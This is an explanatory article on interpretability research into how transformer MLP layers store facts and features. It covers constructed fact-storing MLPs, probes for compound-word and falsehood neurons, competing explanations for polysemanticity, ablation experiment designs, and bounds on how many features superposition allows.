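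In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues at Stanford (2025) calculate the weights of an MLP that stores a chosen set of facts. They represent each fact as a key vector, such as one for "France", and a value vector, such as one for "Paris". The MLP stores the fact if its output for the key has a larger dot product with the correct value than with any other value.

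Like a list of phrases, a set of facts takes a minimum number of bits to specify. For K keys and V possible values, the minimum is K · log₂V, or about 2,400 bits for 1,500 athletes and three sports. A neuron in Pythia 2.8B has about 5,120 input and output weights, so giving each fact its own neuron would use that many weights to store an answer that needs at most 16 bits, even if it could be any of 50,000 tokens.

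Researchers have measured how many facts trained language models store, and found that capacity grows with model size at close to the best possible rate. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu et al., 2026) argues that accounts of fact storage based on individual neurons can't explain this efficiency. This is indirect evidence that trained models spread facts over neurons, though it doesn't show which neurons any particular fact uses.

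In *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs*, Dugan's group explains how to build such a layer. It uses a gated MLP, the design found in Llama and many other recent models, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of its input. The method has four steps:

1. Choose an output vector for each value that separates it well from the others, and compress this vector into a short code with a random matrix. The code's length grows only with the logarithm of the number of values.
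2. Choose random weights for the gates, which provide one of each neuron's two readings.
3. Solve a system of linear equations for the weights of the other reading, so that every key produces the correct code.
4. Use the random matrix to expand the code to full length.

Each number in the code for a key k is a sum over a block of neurons:

c = Σᵣ σ(gᵣ · k)(aᵣ · k)

Here gᵣ and aᵣ are the two sets of input weights of neuron r. In general, every neuron in the layer contributes to every fact, and no small group of neurons accounts for any one fact.

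Their introductory example has a very different layout, in which no fact is spread over several neurons. Each key has +1 in one input position and −1 in another, so 1,000 positions give 999,000 ordered pairs. A layer of 1,000 gated neurons can assign any number to each pair, with only one neuron active at a time. Each neuron is extremely polysemantic. It handles 999 pairs and gives a different output for each, because its second reading depends on the other member of the pair.

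Garcia and colleagues use a simpler construction that also helps explain the Michael Duncan problem. Their MLP approximately compares its input with every stored key, squares each overlap, and adds up the stored values in proportion to the squares. Suppose each full name is a vector of length 1 that combines a first name and a surname in equal parts, and the vectors for different first names and surnames are at right angles. Two full names that share a first name or a surname, but not both, then have an overlap of 0.5. The memory below stores Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan as basketball players.

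| Input | Basketball score from overlaps | Basketball score from squared overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Tim Duncan | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Michael Duncan | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |

Without squaring, Michael Duncan scores as high as the two real basketball players. Squaring halves his score, so a cut-off can exclude him. The MLP estimates these squares by multiplying two random readings of the input in each neuron and adding the results across the layer.

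Other facts still interfere. For well-spread keys and values, the gap between the correct answer and the closest wrong one is at least

1 − C · √(F log F / (m · d))

where F is the number of facts, m the number of neurons, d the number of dimensions in the input, and C a constant. To keep the same guaranteed gap for twice as many facts, the layer needs slightly more than twice as many neurons.

A gap just above zero is enough when the MLP receives exact keys, but the keys it receives from attention are imprecise. Garcia and colleagues inserted trained MLPs of increasing width into a small transformer that had to find a key among irrelevant tokens. Some MLPs stored every fact correctly, but the transformer still made errors because the gap was too narrow. At least in this artificial task, the result supports the earlier argument that a model may need more neurons than a classifier does.

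### What the constructions show about trained models

Dugan and colleagues also trained MLPs on the same sets of facts in the usual way. As they added facts, the size needed grew at a similar rate for the trained and constructed MLPs. A measure of how well the value vectors can be told apart predicted this size in both cases, explaining more than 97% of the variation. The geometry of the value vectors therefore seems to limit fact storage whether the weights are trained or constructed.

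But two MLPs can grow at the same rate and still compute in different ways. The group's tests inside transformers were also far from normal conditions. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* describes a one-layer transformer with its residual connections removed and parts of its attention layer frozen, so that it couldn't bypass the MLP or store the facts elsewhere. This transformer recalled over 99% of the facts in an artificial task. The researchers could also replace the whole MLP with another, and the transformer would give the new MLP's answers without further training.

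Other layouts also work. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that an MLP can recall every fact correctly using three separate neurons for each pair of subject and answer. 1,500 athletes and three sports would take 13,500 neurons, which would easily fit into the five layers that Google DeepMind studied. The proof shows only that this layout is possible. Finding out which layout a trained model uses requires experiments on that model, such as deleting its neurons.

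### A probe for false statements

Even in a trained model, a feature can appear to be spread over many neurons when the probe is combining many weak clues. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a "falsehood" neuron using true and false completions of factual statements, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". Probes with a few neurons did poorly, and accuracy kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer.

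The formula for summing independent neurons shows how little each one needs to contribute. With equal numbers of true and false statements and normally distributed activations, 90% accuracy requires a separation of about 2.56. Since the separation grows with the square root of the number of neurons, each of the 1,024 neurons needs a separation of only 2.56/32, or 0.08. A neuron this weak would be right about 51.6% of the time alone. Real neurons are neither equally good nor independent, but a probe can succeed without any neuron that specialises in falsehood.

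The number 1,024 may not mean much either.

Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the probe detected confusion or dissonance caused by an unexpected completion. "Rome" is a surprising word after "The Eiffel Tower is in", whether or not the model represents the statement as false. A surprising word could slightly affect many neurons, because it changes what the model should predict next.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing the probe on surprising truths and familiar misconceptions. For example, a small model may assign a higher probability to "The capital of Australia is Sydney", which is false, than to "The capital of Australia is Canberra". A probe for falsehood should flag the Sydney sentence, while a probe for surprise should flag whichever sentence the model assigns a lower probability.

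## Other explanations and how to test them

The falsehood probe worked only with hundreds of neurons. For many other features, a probe with one neuron does poorly and a probe with a few does well. Superposition can produce this pattern, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that other arrangements of neurons can too. The table lists five possible explanations and the neuron activations expected under each.

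| Explanation | When the feature is present | On other text |
|---|---|---|
| Union of narrower features | Usually only one of the neurons fires | Few false alarms |
| Intersection of broader features | All the neurons fire | Each neuron fires on a wider class of inputs with a coherent meaning |
| Redundant copies | All the neurons fire | All the neurons fire on the same wrong inputs |
| Rotated axes, no superposition | Most neurons respond a little | Most neurons respond a little to most features |
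| Superposition | All the neurons fire | Each neuron fires on different, unrelated inputs |

### Athletes as a union

Suppose a layer has no neuron for athletes but has one for each of five sports, and each sport accounts for a fifth of all athletes. As an athlete detector, the basketball neuron has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, so its F1 is 0.33. The sum of the five neurons has an F1 of 1. A probe would improve a lot with extra neurons, even though each neuron has a single clear meaning.

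We can distinguish a union from superposition by recording which neurons fire together. A basketball player activates only the basketball neuron in a union, whereas every athlete activates the whole group in superposition.

The published histograms for "social security" are evidence against a union, because all three neurons respond much more strongly to the phrase than to its near misses. If each neuron fires on at least 90% of the phrase's occurrences, all three fire together on at least 70% of them.

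Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that fired on the names of particular kinds of athlete. But when they averaged each neuron's activation for every token in the vocabulary, most of these neurons responded to a sport in general, including its players' names. The neuron for ice hockey players seemed to be a neuron for Canada. The probes used activations only on surnames, so they couldn't have revealed these wider meanings.

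A probe can detect a feature that the model doesn't represent as a unit. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) describes a network with one neuron for each combination of shape and colour. A linear probe would detect "red" by adding the activations of the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on, but Olah sees no reason to say the network has a "red" feature.

A probe may also need more neurons because the neurons have become more specialised. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a larger model might have separate neurons for different reasons a word is in capitals, such as abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. A probe for capital letters would then need more neurons than it would in a small model with one general neuron.

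### Living female soccer players as an intersection

Suppose the feature is "living female soccer player", and the layer has one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer players. If the three properties are independent and each applies to half of the people in the test, one in eight has all three.

| Neurons that must fire | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 |
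| Living and female | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Living, female and soccer | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |

All three neurons fire on every true case, just as they would in superposition, so we can no longer tell the two explanations apart by recording which neurons fire together. But we can compare their false alarms. The "living" neuron fires on living people of every kind, whereas a neuron in superposition fires on things unrelated to the target, such as "prime factors".

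Gurnee and colleagues examined the false alarms of a neuron in Pythia 6.9B that detected passive verbs with high recall but low precision. It also fired on neighbouring prepositions and on some past participles that modify nouns. These are all closely related grammatically, so the neuron probably detects something broader than the passive.

Whether a neuron's inputs share a coherent meaning is partly a matter of judgement. Knives, forks and spoons plainly do, and dice and poetry seem not to, but many cases are less obvious. A stricter test would be to describe the neuron using half of the inputs that activate it, then measure how well that description predicts the other half.

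The inputs that activate a neuron can also have a word in common. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy*, compared neuron activations for 407 words with several senses, in nine models that included Pythia 1B. The same word in two senses, such as a river bank and a bank that lends money, produced more similar activations than two different words with the same meaning. A neuron that fires on both kinds of bank may just detect the word "bank", so its response to both meanings isn't evidence of superposition. Shared words can't explain the compound-word neurons, because the test of those neurons included thousands of near misses that share a word with the target, and "prime factors" shares no word with "International Coven".

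However, those two phrases come from neuron 111. For the three neurons in the "social security" sum, the histograms put all unrelated text in a single group. If one neuron fired on government programmes, another on insurance and a third on retirement, "social security" might be one of the few phrases that activated all three, and the histograms and the sum would look much the same. Gurnee and colleagues' findings on other neurons of this kind make superposition more likely, but a list of the phrases that activate these three would be much better evidence.

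### Redundant copies

If the three neurons were exact copies, their sum would work no better than one of them. Adding them would only triple every activation, so any false alarm that produced a higher activation than the true phrase would still do so. Imperfect copies could help a little because their individual errors would partly cancel, but they would still share their main false alarms. The near-perfect separation on ordinary text is good evidence against redundancy within that group of three.

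Counting shared false alarms would test this directly, since exact copies would share all of them and independent neurons very few.

The layer may contain copies of the selected neurons that the probe left out, because a probe limited to a few neurons gains nothing from a second copy of one it already uses. These copies could hide the effect of deleting a neuron, as may have happened with French in the largest model. To find them, Gurnee and colleagues recommend removing the selected neurons, training a new probe and repeating.

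### Single neurons against random axes

The fourth explanation is that the layer has no more features than neurons, but the features' directions don't line up with the neuron axes. If the directions are arbitrary, a neuron should be no better at detecting a feature than any other axis in the same space.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this on the compound words in layers 1 to 4 of Pythia 1B:

1. Multiply the layer's 8,192 activations by a random 8,192 × 8,192 matrix. Each new axis is then a random weighted sum of all the neurons.
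2. Find the 100 axes with the largest difference between their average values on the phrase and on near misses.
3. Train a separate one-axis probe on each of them and keep the best 50 scores on texts that played no part in the training.
4. Repeat this for five random matrices and average the scores, then compare them with the best 50 scores for the original neurons.

The single neurons scored higher than the random axes. (The matrix isn't exactly a rotation, because its axes are typically about 0.6° away from right angles with one another, but this hardly matters when each probe uses a single axis.)

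Random axes should do badly if a few neurons carry the feature. Suppose one neuron's average activation is three standard deviations higher on the phrase than on near misses, and the other neurons carry only independent noise of the same size. A random axis of length 1 typically gives this neuron a weight of about 1/√8192, or 0.011, and even the best of 8,192 random axes gives it only about 0.04. Along that best axis, the averages for the phrase and the near misses differ by a little over a tenth of a standard deviation, which is almost useless for detection.

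The result is good evidence against arbitrary directions, but more limited mixing of neurons could also explain it. For example, the layer could consist of pairs of neurons that each mix two features, like the earlier pair with activations of (2, 1) and (1, 2). Each neuron would still perform far better than a random axis, although the layer would have exactly as many features as neurons. The comparison also doesn't show that there are more features than neurons. To support that claim, Gurnee and colleagues point out that GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons and probably contains information about more people than that.

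The near misses make the test easy for random axes too. Texts that mention social security tend to be about taxes, retirement or politics, which can shift hundreds of neurons slightly, and a random axis adds up many of these small shifts. Gurnee and colleagues therefore think that the comparison understates the advantage of the neuron axes. They may be right, but easy negatives also make the neurons look better than they are, as the activations on ordinary text showed. Both kinds of axis would do much worse on ordinary text, and we would have to repeat the comparison there to find out which gets worse by more.

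Arora and colleagues found newer evidence for a meaningful neuron basis in a different task. They looked for the smallest set of units that could explain how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verbs such as "is" and "are". They needed about 100 times fewer neuron activations than coordinates of the MLP layer's output, where no nonlinearity picks out particular axes. The output isn't a rotated copy of the activations, so this isn't a pure test of rotation. But it does show that the choice of axes can matter a great deal for what a model computes, and not only for how well a probe scores.

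### The kink in the loss

Random axes also help to interpret the kink in the logistic loss, the point where extra neurons stop improving a probe. Before the kink, the loss falls roughly as a power law:

L(k) = c · k^(−α)

Here k is the number of neurons and c and α are constants. If α = 0.5, for example, halving the loss takes four times as many neurons. When Gurnee and colleagues repeated the measurement with random axes instead of neurons, the loss was generally higher, which again suggests that the neuron basis is meaningful.

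But the curve for the random axes also had a kink, which casts doubt on whether the kink shows how many neurons the model uses for a phrase. Each random axis mixes all 8,192 neurons, so a kink at 50 random axes couldn't mean that the model uses 50 neurons. Whatever causes the kink there could also cause it in the neuron basis.

The probe's training may be one cause. If a probe already separates the two classes, doubling its weights lowers the loss further. For example, doubling a text's score from 3 to 6 lowers its loss from 0.049 to 0.0025. Gurnee's method for comparing many values of k penalises large weights, which prevents the loss from falling indefinitely. The point where extra neurons stop helping may therefore depend on the strength of the penalty. Repeating the measurement with several penalties, and with ordinary text as the negative class, would show how far that point moves.

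### Information that the model may not use

All these tests examine the activations of one layer, so they don't show what later layers do with those activations. If the output vectors of the three "social security" neurons were set to zero, nothing those neurons compute could reach the rest of the model, but their activations would stay the same, and so would every probe score and histogram.

*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes the same limit in neuroscience, where knowing what information a brain region contains doesn't show how the brain uses it. How strongly a unit responds to a category also doesn't reliably indicate its importance. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that silencing a single neuron in a deep network usually had little effect on classification accuracy, and that the size of the effect wasn't strongly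 related to the neuron's selectivity.

Researchers have to change the information to find out whether a model uses it. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) describes a method that ranks neurons by their importance for some property, such as the tense of "was", and modifies the top k. If the model's output changes, later layers use something in those neurons. The researchers must then check that only the intended property has changed, since a modification could also change the output by turning it into nonsense.

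Gurnee and colleagues do not report deleting compound-word neurons, alone or in groups, and no later study appears to have done so. The closest experiments removed the output of whole MLP layers. In *From Tokens to Words*, removing the layers that seemed to retrieve a split word sharply reduced the number of words recovered, while removing the same share of random MLP layers had little or no effect. Busigin and Pinter removed the output of a single early MLP layer at a word's last piece, and the similarity between the split word and the intact word fell from 0.95 to 0.78. These results show that early MLP layers matter for assembling words, but they do not identify the neurons responsible.

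Gurnee's team did try deleting neurons for facts about people. They had found individual neurons that predicted a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive. They gave the model a few worked examples and asked it to classify people by these properties. Deleting one of the neurons had very little effect on the model's answers.

The team suggested that the model may have worked out the fact earlier, so that the neuron merely responds to it, or that other neurons may carry the same information. A feature shared among many neurons would give the same result, because if 50 neurons contribute equally to an answer, deleting one removes only 2% of the signal. The negative result is therefore weak evidence about superposition, and researchers need to delete whole groups of neurons to test for it.

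The effect of a group can also differ from the sum of its members' effects. Busigin and Pinter found this with attention heads that carry information from the first piece of a split word to the last. Copying the output of one head from a successful run into a failed one closed 17% of the gap between the two runs, and copying two other heads together closed 7%. Copying all three closed 39%, more than the 24% sum of the separate effects.

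### A decisive experiment

A causal test for "social security" would need a measure of the predictions that depend on the whole phrase. The word "number" is a likely continuation, but "security" or "social" might make it a little more likely on its own. The measure can subtract these separate contributions, like the excess that Google DeepMind calculated for athletes' names:

E = s(social security) − s(other word, security) − s(social, other word) + s(neither word)

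Here s is the model's score for "number" as the next token. With made-up scores of 8, 3, 2 and 1, E = 8 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 4. Researchers could use one set of texts to choose several suitable continuations and another to measure E.

The experiment would then have four parts:

1. **Choose the group.** Select the neurons on ordinary text, and fix the choice before measuring any predictions.
2. **Remove the signal.** At the token "security" in "social security", replace the neurons' activations with their averages on near misses, and measure how far E falls.
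3. **Insert the signal.** In texts that end in "national security", give the same neurons the activations they had on "social security". If the group is enough to signal the phrase, the score for "number" should rise.
4. **Compare with other groups.** Do the same with many groups of equal size from the same layer. These neurons should be about as active on "security" and have output vectors of similar length. Most randomly chosen neurons would be close to their averages already, so replacing their activations would change almost nothing and make any other group look important.

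Ait Hou and Hwa ran a similar comparison on GPT-2, using words with two senses. They replaced the activations of 142 neurons per group with their averages and measured perplexity, which rises when the model predicts the text worse. The table gives the results for 53 words.

| Neurons replaced | Change on sentences with sense A | Change on sentences with sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
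| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Respond equally to both senses | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Each selective group mainly affected its own sense, and a "social security" experiment should test for the same kind of result. But replacing random neurons changed the perplexity on sense A slightly more than replacing the sense A neurons did, in the opposite direction. The "social security" experiment should therefore measure how much the effect varies between random groups, not just its average, and check whether the chosen group falls clearly outside that range.

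Deleting neurons could also help distinguish the five explanations. If the neurons form a union, deleting one would remove the effect for one kind of case but not the others. If they are redundant copies, deleting one would have little effect unless the rest were deleted too. Deleting the "female" neuron from the soccer example would affect the model's predictions about women in general. In superposition, deleting one neuron should slightly impair the model's handling of many unrelated phrases, while deleting the group should impair its handling of "social security" far more than its handling of the other phrases.

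The same experiment could give a better estimate of the group's size than the kink does. Arora and colleagues use a measure called faithfulness, which compares the model's behaviour when only the chosen neurons keep their normal activations with its behaviour when none or all of them do:

faithfulness = (m_group − m_none) / (m_all − m_none)

For "social security", m would be E, and "all" could mean every neuron in the early MLP layers at the token "security". A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but averages out the chosen neurons and keeps the rest. A perfect group has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. In the verb task, about 200 neurons came close to both. If the three well-known neurons gave a faithfulness of 0.1 for "social security" and a hundred neurons gave 0.95, those three would be only a small part of the model's detector.

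Experiments on groups this small are practical in current models. Arora and colleagues sorted 23 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct into six clusters by their apparent role in naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they suppressed the "Texas" cluster, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing the activations of five of the six clusters changed the model's top answer. They chose the strength of the change separately for each cluster, which makes an effect easier to obtain than in an experiment that inserts only naturally occurring activations.

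If deleting a group of neurons had no effect, the result would be harder to interpret. Compound-word neurons occur in several early layers, so later ones might detect the phrase again after researchers deleted the first group. Attention could also bring information about "social" directly to a later token. Researchers would have to delete the groups in all the early layers together before concluding that the model doesn't need them.

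## Why no single rotation gives each feature its own axis

Although single neurons detect compound words better than random axes do, a layer's features may still be tilted relative to the neuron axes. If the layer has no more features than neurons, one rotation would line up every feature with its own axis, and researchers could interpret the new axes one at a time.

A rotation can always give one feature its own axis, but it generally can't do so for two features that share a neuron. If a layer has more features than dimensions, no linear change of coordinates can give every feature its own axis.

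### Turning a three-neuron sum into an axis

Take the three "social security" neurons and replace their axes with three new ones at right angles to each other:

u₁ = (1, 1, 1)/√3

u₂ = (1, −1, 0)/√2

u₃ = (1, 1, −2)/√6

A token's coordinate on each new axis is the dot product of its activations with that axis. The activations in the table are invented.

| Text | Neuron activations | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ |
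|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | (2, 2, 2) | 3.46 | 0 | 0 |
| A phrase that activates only neuron 1 | (2, 0, 0) | 1.15 | 1.41 | 0.82 |
| A phrase that activates only neuron 3 | (0, 0, 2) | 1.15 | 0 | −1.63 |

"Social security" now lies entirely on u₁. The coordinate on that axis is the sum of the three activations divided by √3, so it separates the phrase from other text as well as the sum does. The same method works for a feature spread over a hundred neurons with unequal weights. The feature's direction becomes one axis, and the other axes can be any that are at right angles to it and to each other.

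### Two phrases that share a neuron

Suppose "prime factors" activates neurons 3, 4 and 5, so that it shares neuron 3 with "social security". Their directions are

social security: (1, 1, 1, 0, 0)/√3

prime factors: (0, 0, 1, 1, 1)/√3

The directions for "social security" and "prime factors" have a cosine of 1/3, so the angle between them is about 70.5°. A rotation leaves all angles unchanged, so it can't place these two directions on axes that are 90° apart. If one axis points along "social security", then "prime factors" has a third of its length on that axis. The best compromise leaves each axis about 10° away from its phrase's direction. A phrase of length 1 then has a component of 0.99 on its own axis and 0.17 on the other.

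Larger groups have the same problem, because activations after a GeLU are almost never far below zero. If two directions contain no negative numbers, every neuron they share adds a positive amount to their dot product and nothing can cancel it. They are at right angles only if they share no neurons at all. A rotation can therefore separate features that each use several neurons, but not features that use the same neuron. (There is an exception for neurons that are usually partly active. A feature can lower such a neuron's activation, so its direction, measured from the usual level, can contain negative numbers.)

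A linear change of coordinates that doesn't preserve right angles can still separate the two phrases. For "social security", it uses the combination

3a₁ + 3a₂ + 2a₃ − a₄ − a₅

If each phrase produces an activation of 2 in its three neurons, this gives 16 for "social security" and 0 for "prime factors". Reversing the order of the weights gives a detector for "prime factors" that doesn't respond to "social security".

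Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, describe such cases by giving each feature two vectors. The representation vector is what the feature adds to the activations, and the probe vector contains the weights that read the feature out. To avoid interference, each probe vector has to be at right angles to the other features' representation vectors, but the representation vectors don't have to be at right angles to one another.

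Garg and colleagues show that a feature's representation and its probe can point in very different directions. They start with nearly perpendicular directions, one per feature, each serving as both representation and probe. They then add one long vector to all the representations and a second long vector to all the probes. These two vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the original directions. If they are three times as long as the original directions, all the representations are nearly parallel, with cosines of about 0.9, and each feature's probe is nearly perpendicular to its representation, with a cosine of about 0.1. The read-outs still work, although guaranteeing this requires many more dimensions.

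So a feature need not have one "true" direction that a rotation could place on an axis. But if all the vectors must have a length close to 1 and the read-outs must be accurate, then each feature's two vectors nearly coincide and the vectors of different features are nearly at right angles, as in the usual picture.

Separating nearly parallel features also amplifies noise. For two features at an angle θ, a probe that reads one and ignores the other has length 1/sin θ. This length is 1.06 at 70.5° but 5.8 at 10°, where noise in the activations affects the read-out almost six times as much as it would with perpendicular features.

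### More features than dimensions

A layer with n neurons has n coordinates, and any invertible linear change of coordinates leaves it with n. So no such change can give each of n + 1 features its own coordinate.

Adding an extra read-out for the last feature doesn't solve the problem. Among n + 1 feature directions in n dimensions, at least one is a weighted sum of the others. A linear read-out's response to that feature is the same weighted sum of its responses to the other features. So if the read-out gives zero for all the others, it also gives zero for the feature it is supposed to detect.

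Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate crowding with three colours in a plane:

red = (1, 0)

green = (−1/2, √3/2)

blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The directions for red, green and blue are 120° apart and add up to zero. A rotation turns all three together, so they stay 120° apart. A skewed change of coordinates can move red to (1, 0) and green to (0, 1), but blue equals minus red minus green, so it moves to (−1, −1) and changes both coordinates instead of having its own.

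The table shows what happens if we read each colour along its own direction.

| Colours at full strength | Red | Green | Blue | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Red, green and blue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one colour present, the ReLU removes all the interference. With two, the output still shows the right colours, but at half strength. With three, the colours cancel and none can be recovered. Some mixtures also can't be told apart by any method. For example, dark red (one-third red, no green or blue) lands on the same point as salmon (full red, two-thirds green and two-thirds blue). Ivanitskiy and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by allowing at most two colours at a time.

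Compound words suit this arrangement because only one two-token phrase can end at a given token. Suppose each phrase activates three neurons equally in a layer of 8,192 neurons, the layer size in Pythia 1B. The table gives the largest number of phrases each method could separate.

| Method | Maximum number of phrases | Read-out for a wrong phrase |
|---|---|---|
| One rotation | 2,730 | 0 |
| Any invertible linear change of coordinates | 8,192 | 0 |
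| A separate read-out and cut-off for each phrase | about 11 million | up to 1/3 |

A rotation works only if the groups of three neurons share no neurons, so it can handle only a third as many phrases as there are neurons. The last method allows two groups to share one neuron but not two. A wrong phrase then produces at most 1/3 of the correct value, and a cut-off of 2/3 removes it. The layer has about 33.5 million pairs of neurons, and each group uses three of those pairs, so there can be at most about 11 million groups.

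That figure counts only possible activation patterns. The layer's weights also have to specify which phrases produce them, which sets a lower limit.

### How many features a layer can store

Other features can occur together, so their interference adds up. Garg and colleagues calculate how many dimensions a layer needs if at most k of its m features are active at once. They assume that the activations are a sum

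x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i, between −1 and 1, and aᵢ is its representation vector. The read-out bᵢ · x must be within ε of zᵢ for every feature and every allowed input.

Random directions are good enough. Give each feature a vector whose d entries are randomly +1/√d or −1/√d, and use the same vector as its probe. If every pair of vectors has a dot product smaller than ε/k, then k active features together cause an error smaller than ε. The probability that random vectors fail this condition falls quickly as d grows, and the calculation shows that a suitable set exists when

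d = 4k² ln m / ε²

If the error is below 0.5, we can tell whether a yes-or-no feature is present by using a cut-off of 0.5. The table gives the number of dimensions this formula requires.

| Features active at once | One million features | One billion features |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 880 | 1,300 |
| 5 | 5,500 | 8,300 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 33,000 |
| 20 | 88,000 | 133,000 |

Storing a thousand times as many features requires only 50% more dimensions, but doubling the number of features active at once requires four times as many dimensions. According to the formula, 8,192 dimensions can store a million features if no more than six are active at once.

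No cleverer choice of vectors can do much better. Garg and colleagues prove that linear read-outs need at least on the order of (k² / log k) · log(m/k) dimensions. The proof considers a table of all the dot products bᵢ · aⱼ, which should be close to 1 on the diagonal and close to 0 elsewhere:

1. The table has rank at most d, meaning that at most d of its rows are independent, because all the vectors have d dimensions.
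2. By a theorem of the mathematician Noga Alon, a table with ones on the diagonal and only small numbers elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, every large enough set of features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
3. A theorem about graphs then implies that some feature's read-out receives this much interference from at least 2k others.
4. At least k of these push the read-out in the same direction, so an input that contains those k features produces an error greater than ε.

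Adding a bias and an activation function such as a ReLU to each read-out doesn't remove this requirement. If the output is higher whenever the feature is present, the weighted sum going into the function must also be higher, so a cut-off on the sum alone would detect the feature.

More complicated decoding needs fewer dimensions. On the order of k log(m/k) are enough if the decoder can search all combinations of feature strengths that would produce the observed activations and choose the one with the smallest total strength. This is a standard result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. A neuron in the next layer can't do this search because it only takes one weighted sum and applies one nonlinearity.

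These results cover the worst case, in which the active features are the ones that interfere most. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study yes-or-no features and ask only whether the read-out identifies the active ones. If the directions are well spread and the features occur independently, the number active at once can be on the order of d / log n, where n is the number of features, compared with about √d in the worst case. The limit is higher because interference from independent features partly cancels. Text probably falls between the two cases, because features related to the same subject tend to occur together.

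The results apply more directly to the residual stream than to MLP neurons because they rely on vectors with both positive and negative entries, whereas activations after a GeLU are mostly positive. They also don't establish how many features the next layer can use. Garg and colleagues point out that a layer can make only as many linear readings as it has neurons, even if the stream makes a million features available.

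### Counting features against neurons

The argument against a single linear change of coordinates assumes that each feature adds a fixed direction to the activations and that there are more features than dimensions. The "social security" result alone doesn't prove the second assumption, because a skewed change of coordinates could still separate up to 8,192 phrases.

Gurnee and colleagues call the missing step "evidently true" and support it with a counting argument. Their main example is that GPT-3 probably stores information about more people than it has neurons (about 5 million, in 96 layers of 49,152). Recognising a full name also requires a nonlinearity, as the Michael Duncan example showed.

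It is reasonable to compare the number of people a model detects with its total number of neurons, even though superposition concerns a single layer, because the model could detect different people in different layers. If it detected exactly as many people as it had neurons and spread them evenly across layers, no layer would need superposition.

But the argument rests on an estimate that nobody has checked. Gurnee and colleagues don't count the people GPT-3 can identify, and they experimented on much smaller models. Layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B, where they plotted compound-word neurons, have a total of 24,576 neurons. The experiment covered 21 phrases, though those layers plausibly detect more phrases than they have neurons.

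A more basic objection is that a model may not need a separate feature for each person. Suppose a layer records 23 yes-or-no properties, such as whether someone is alive or plays a sport, as +1 or −1 on 23 axes. These properties have about 8.4 million combinations, more than GPT-3 has neurons. To detect one person, we can multiply each coordinate by that person's value on the same axis and add the products. The right person scores 23, and anyone with a different combination scores at most 21.

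The counting argument depends on what counts as a feature. This layer has millions of features in 23 dimensions if each person counts as one, but if only the properties count, it has 23 features and each already has its own axis.

The model must work out a person's properties from the name. The tokens "Michael" and "Jordan" don't contain the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball, so some earlier computation has to distinguish him from Michael Duncan. This is a good reason to expect the model to treat many names individually, but it doesn't show that each name has its own direction, because the lookup could be spread across the layer in a more complicated way.

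The count is more certain for the residual stream. Pythia 1B has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens but its stream has only 2,048 dimensions, so the token vectors can't all be at right angles to each other. We can't infer from this how many features the MLP neurons represent, since each MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

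A layer with few features could still have polysemantic neurons. For example, training might produce an arrangement that mixes features across neurons but works nearly as well as giving each feature its own neuron. One linear change of coordinates could then still separate the features.

People may also fail to recognise the concept that a neuron represents. A neuron that fires on whales, bats and cows would look polysemantic to someone who had never heard of mammals. We can't easily think of a concept that covers both "prime factors" and "International Coven", but one may still exist.

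Some features may not correspond to directions. Small transformers that learn to add numbers modulo 113 tend to represent the numbers as positions on circles, using sines and cosines. A circle has room for all 113 numbers but takes up only two dimensions. Treating "the number is 57" as one of 113 separate linear features would suggest superposition, but two coordinates describe the arrangement more simply. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also note that some features found in trained networks have more complicated shapes than a single line.

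### Searching for a rotation

Researchers can also search for the rotation instead of debating whether it exists. For any square matrix B, the matrix

R = e^(B − Bᵀ)

is a rotation, where Bᵀ is B with its rows and columns exchanged. A computer can therefore adjust the entries of B freely to make the rotated description as simple as possible. For example, it could look for axes that each affect only a few axes in the next layer. In a layer of 8,192 neurons, the search has about 33.6 million angles to set. In the residual stream, researchers can then build the rotation into the model's parameters.

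Superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, is a strong objection to searching for a rotation that gives each feature its own axis. The search will always return some rotation, but even the best one will have axes that mix several features.

Such a mixture isn't one of the model's real concepts if the rest of the model treats the things in it differently. Neuron 111 fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven", but very different words follow the two phrases, so a model that treated them as the same thing would make poor predictions. The model must distinguish them using other neurons or the tokens themselves. A mixture could be a real concept if the model doesn't distinguish the things in it. This might be true of an image model that uses one feature for both dog heads and car fronts, if the two never appear together in its training data.

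### The Local Interaction Basis

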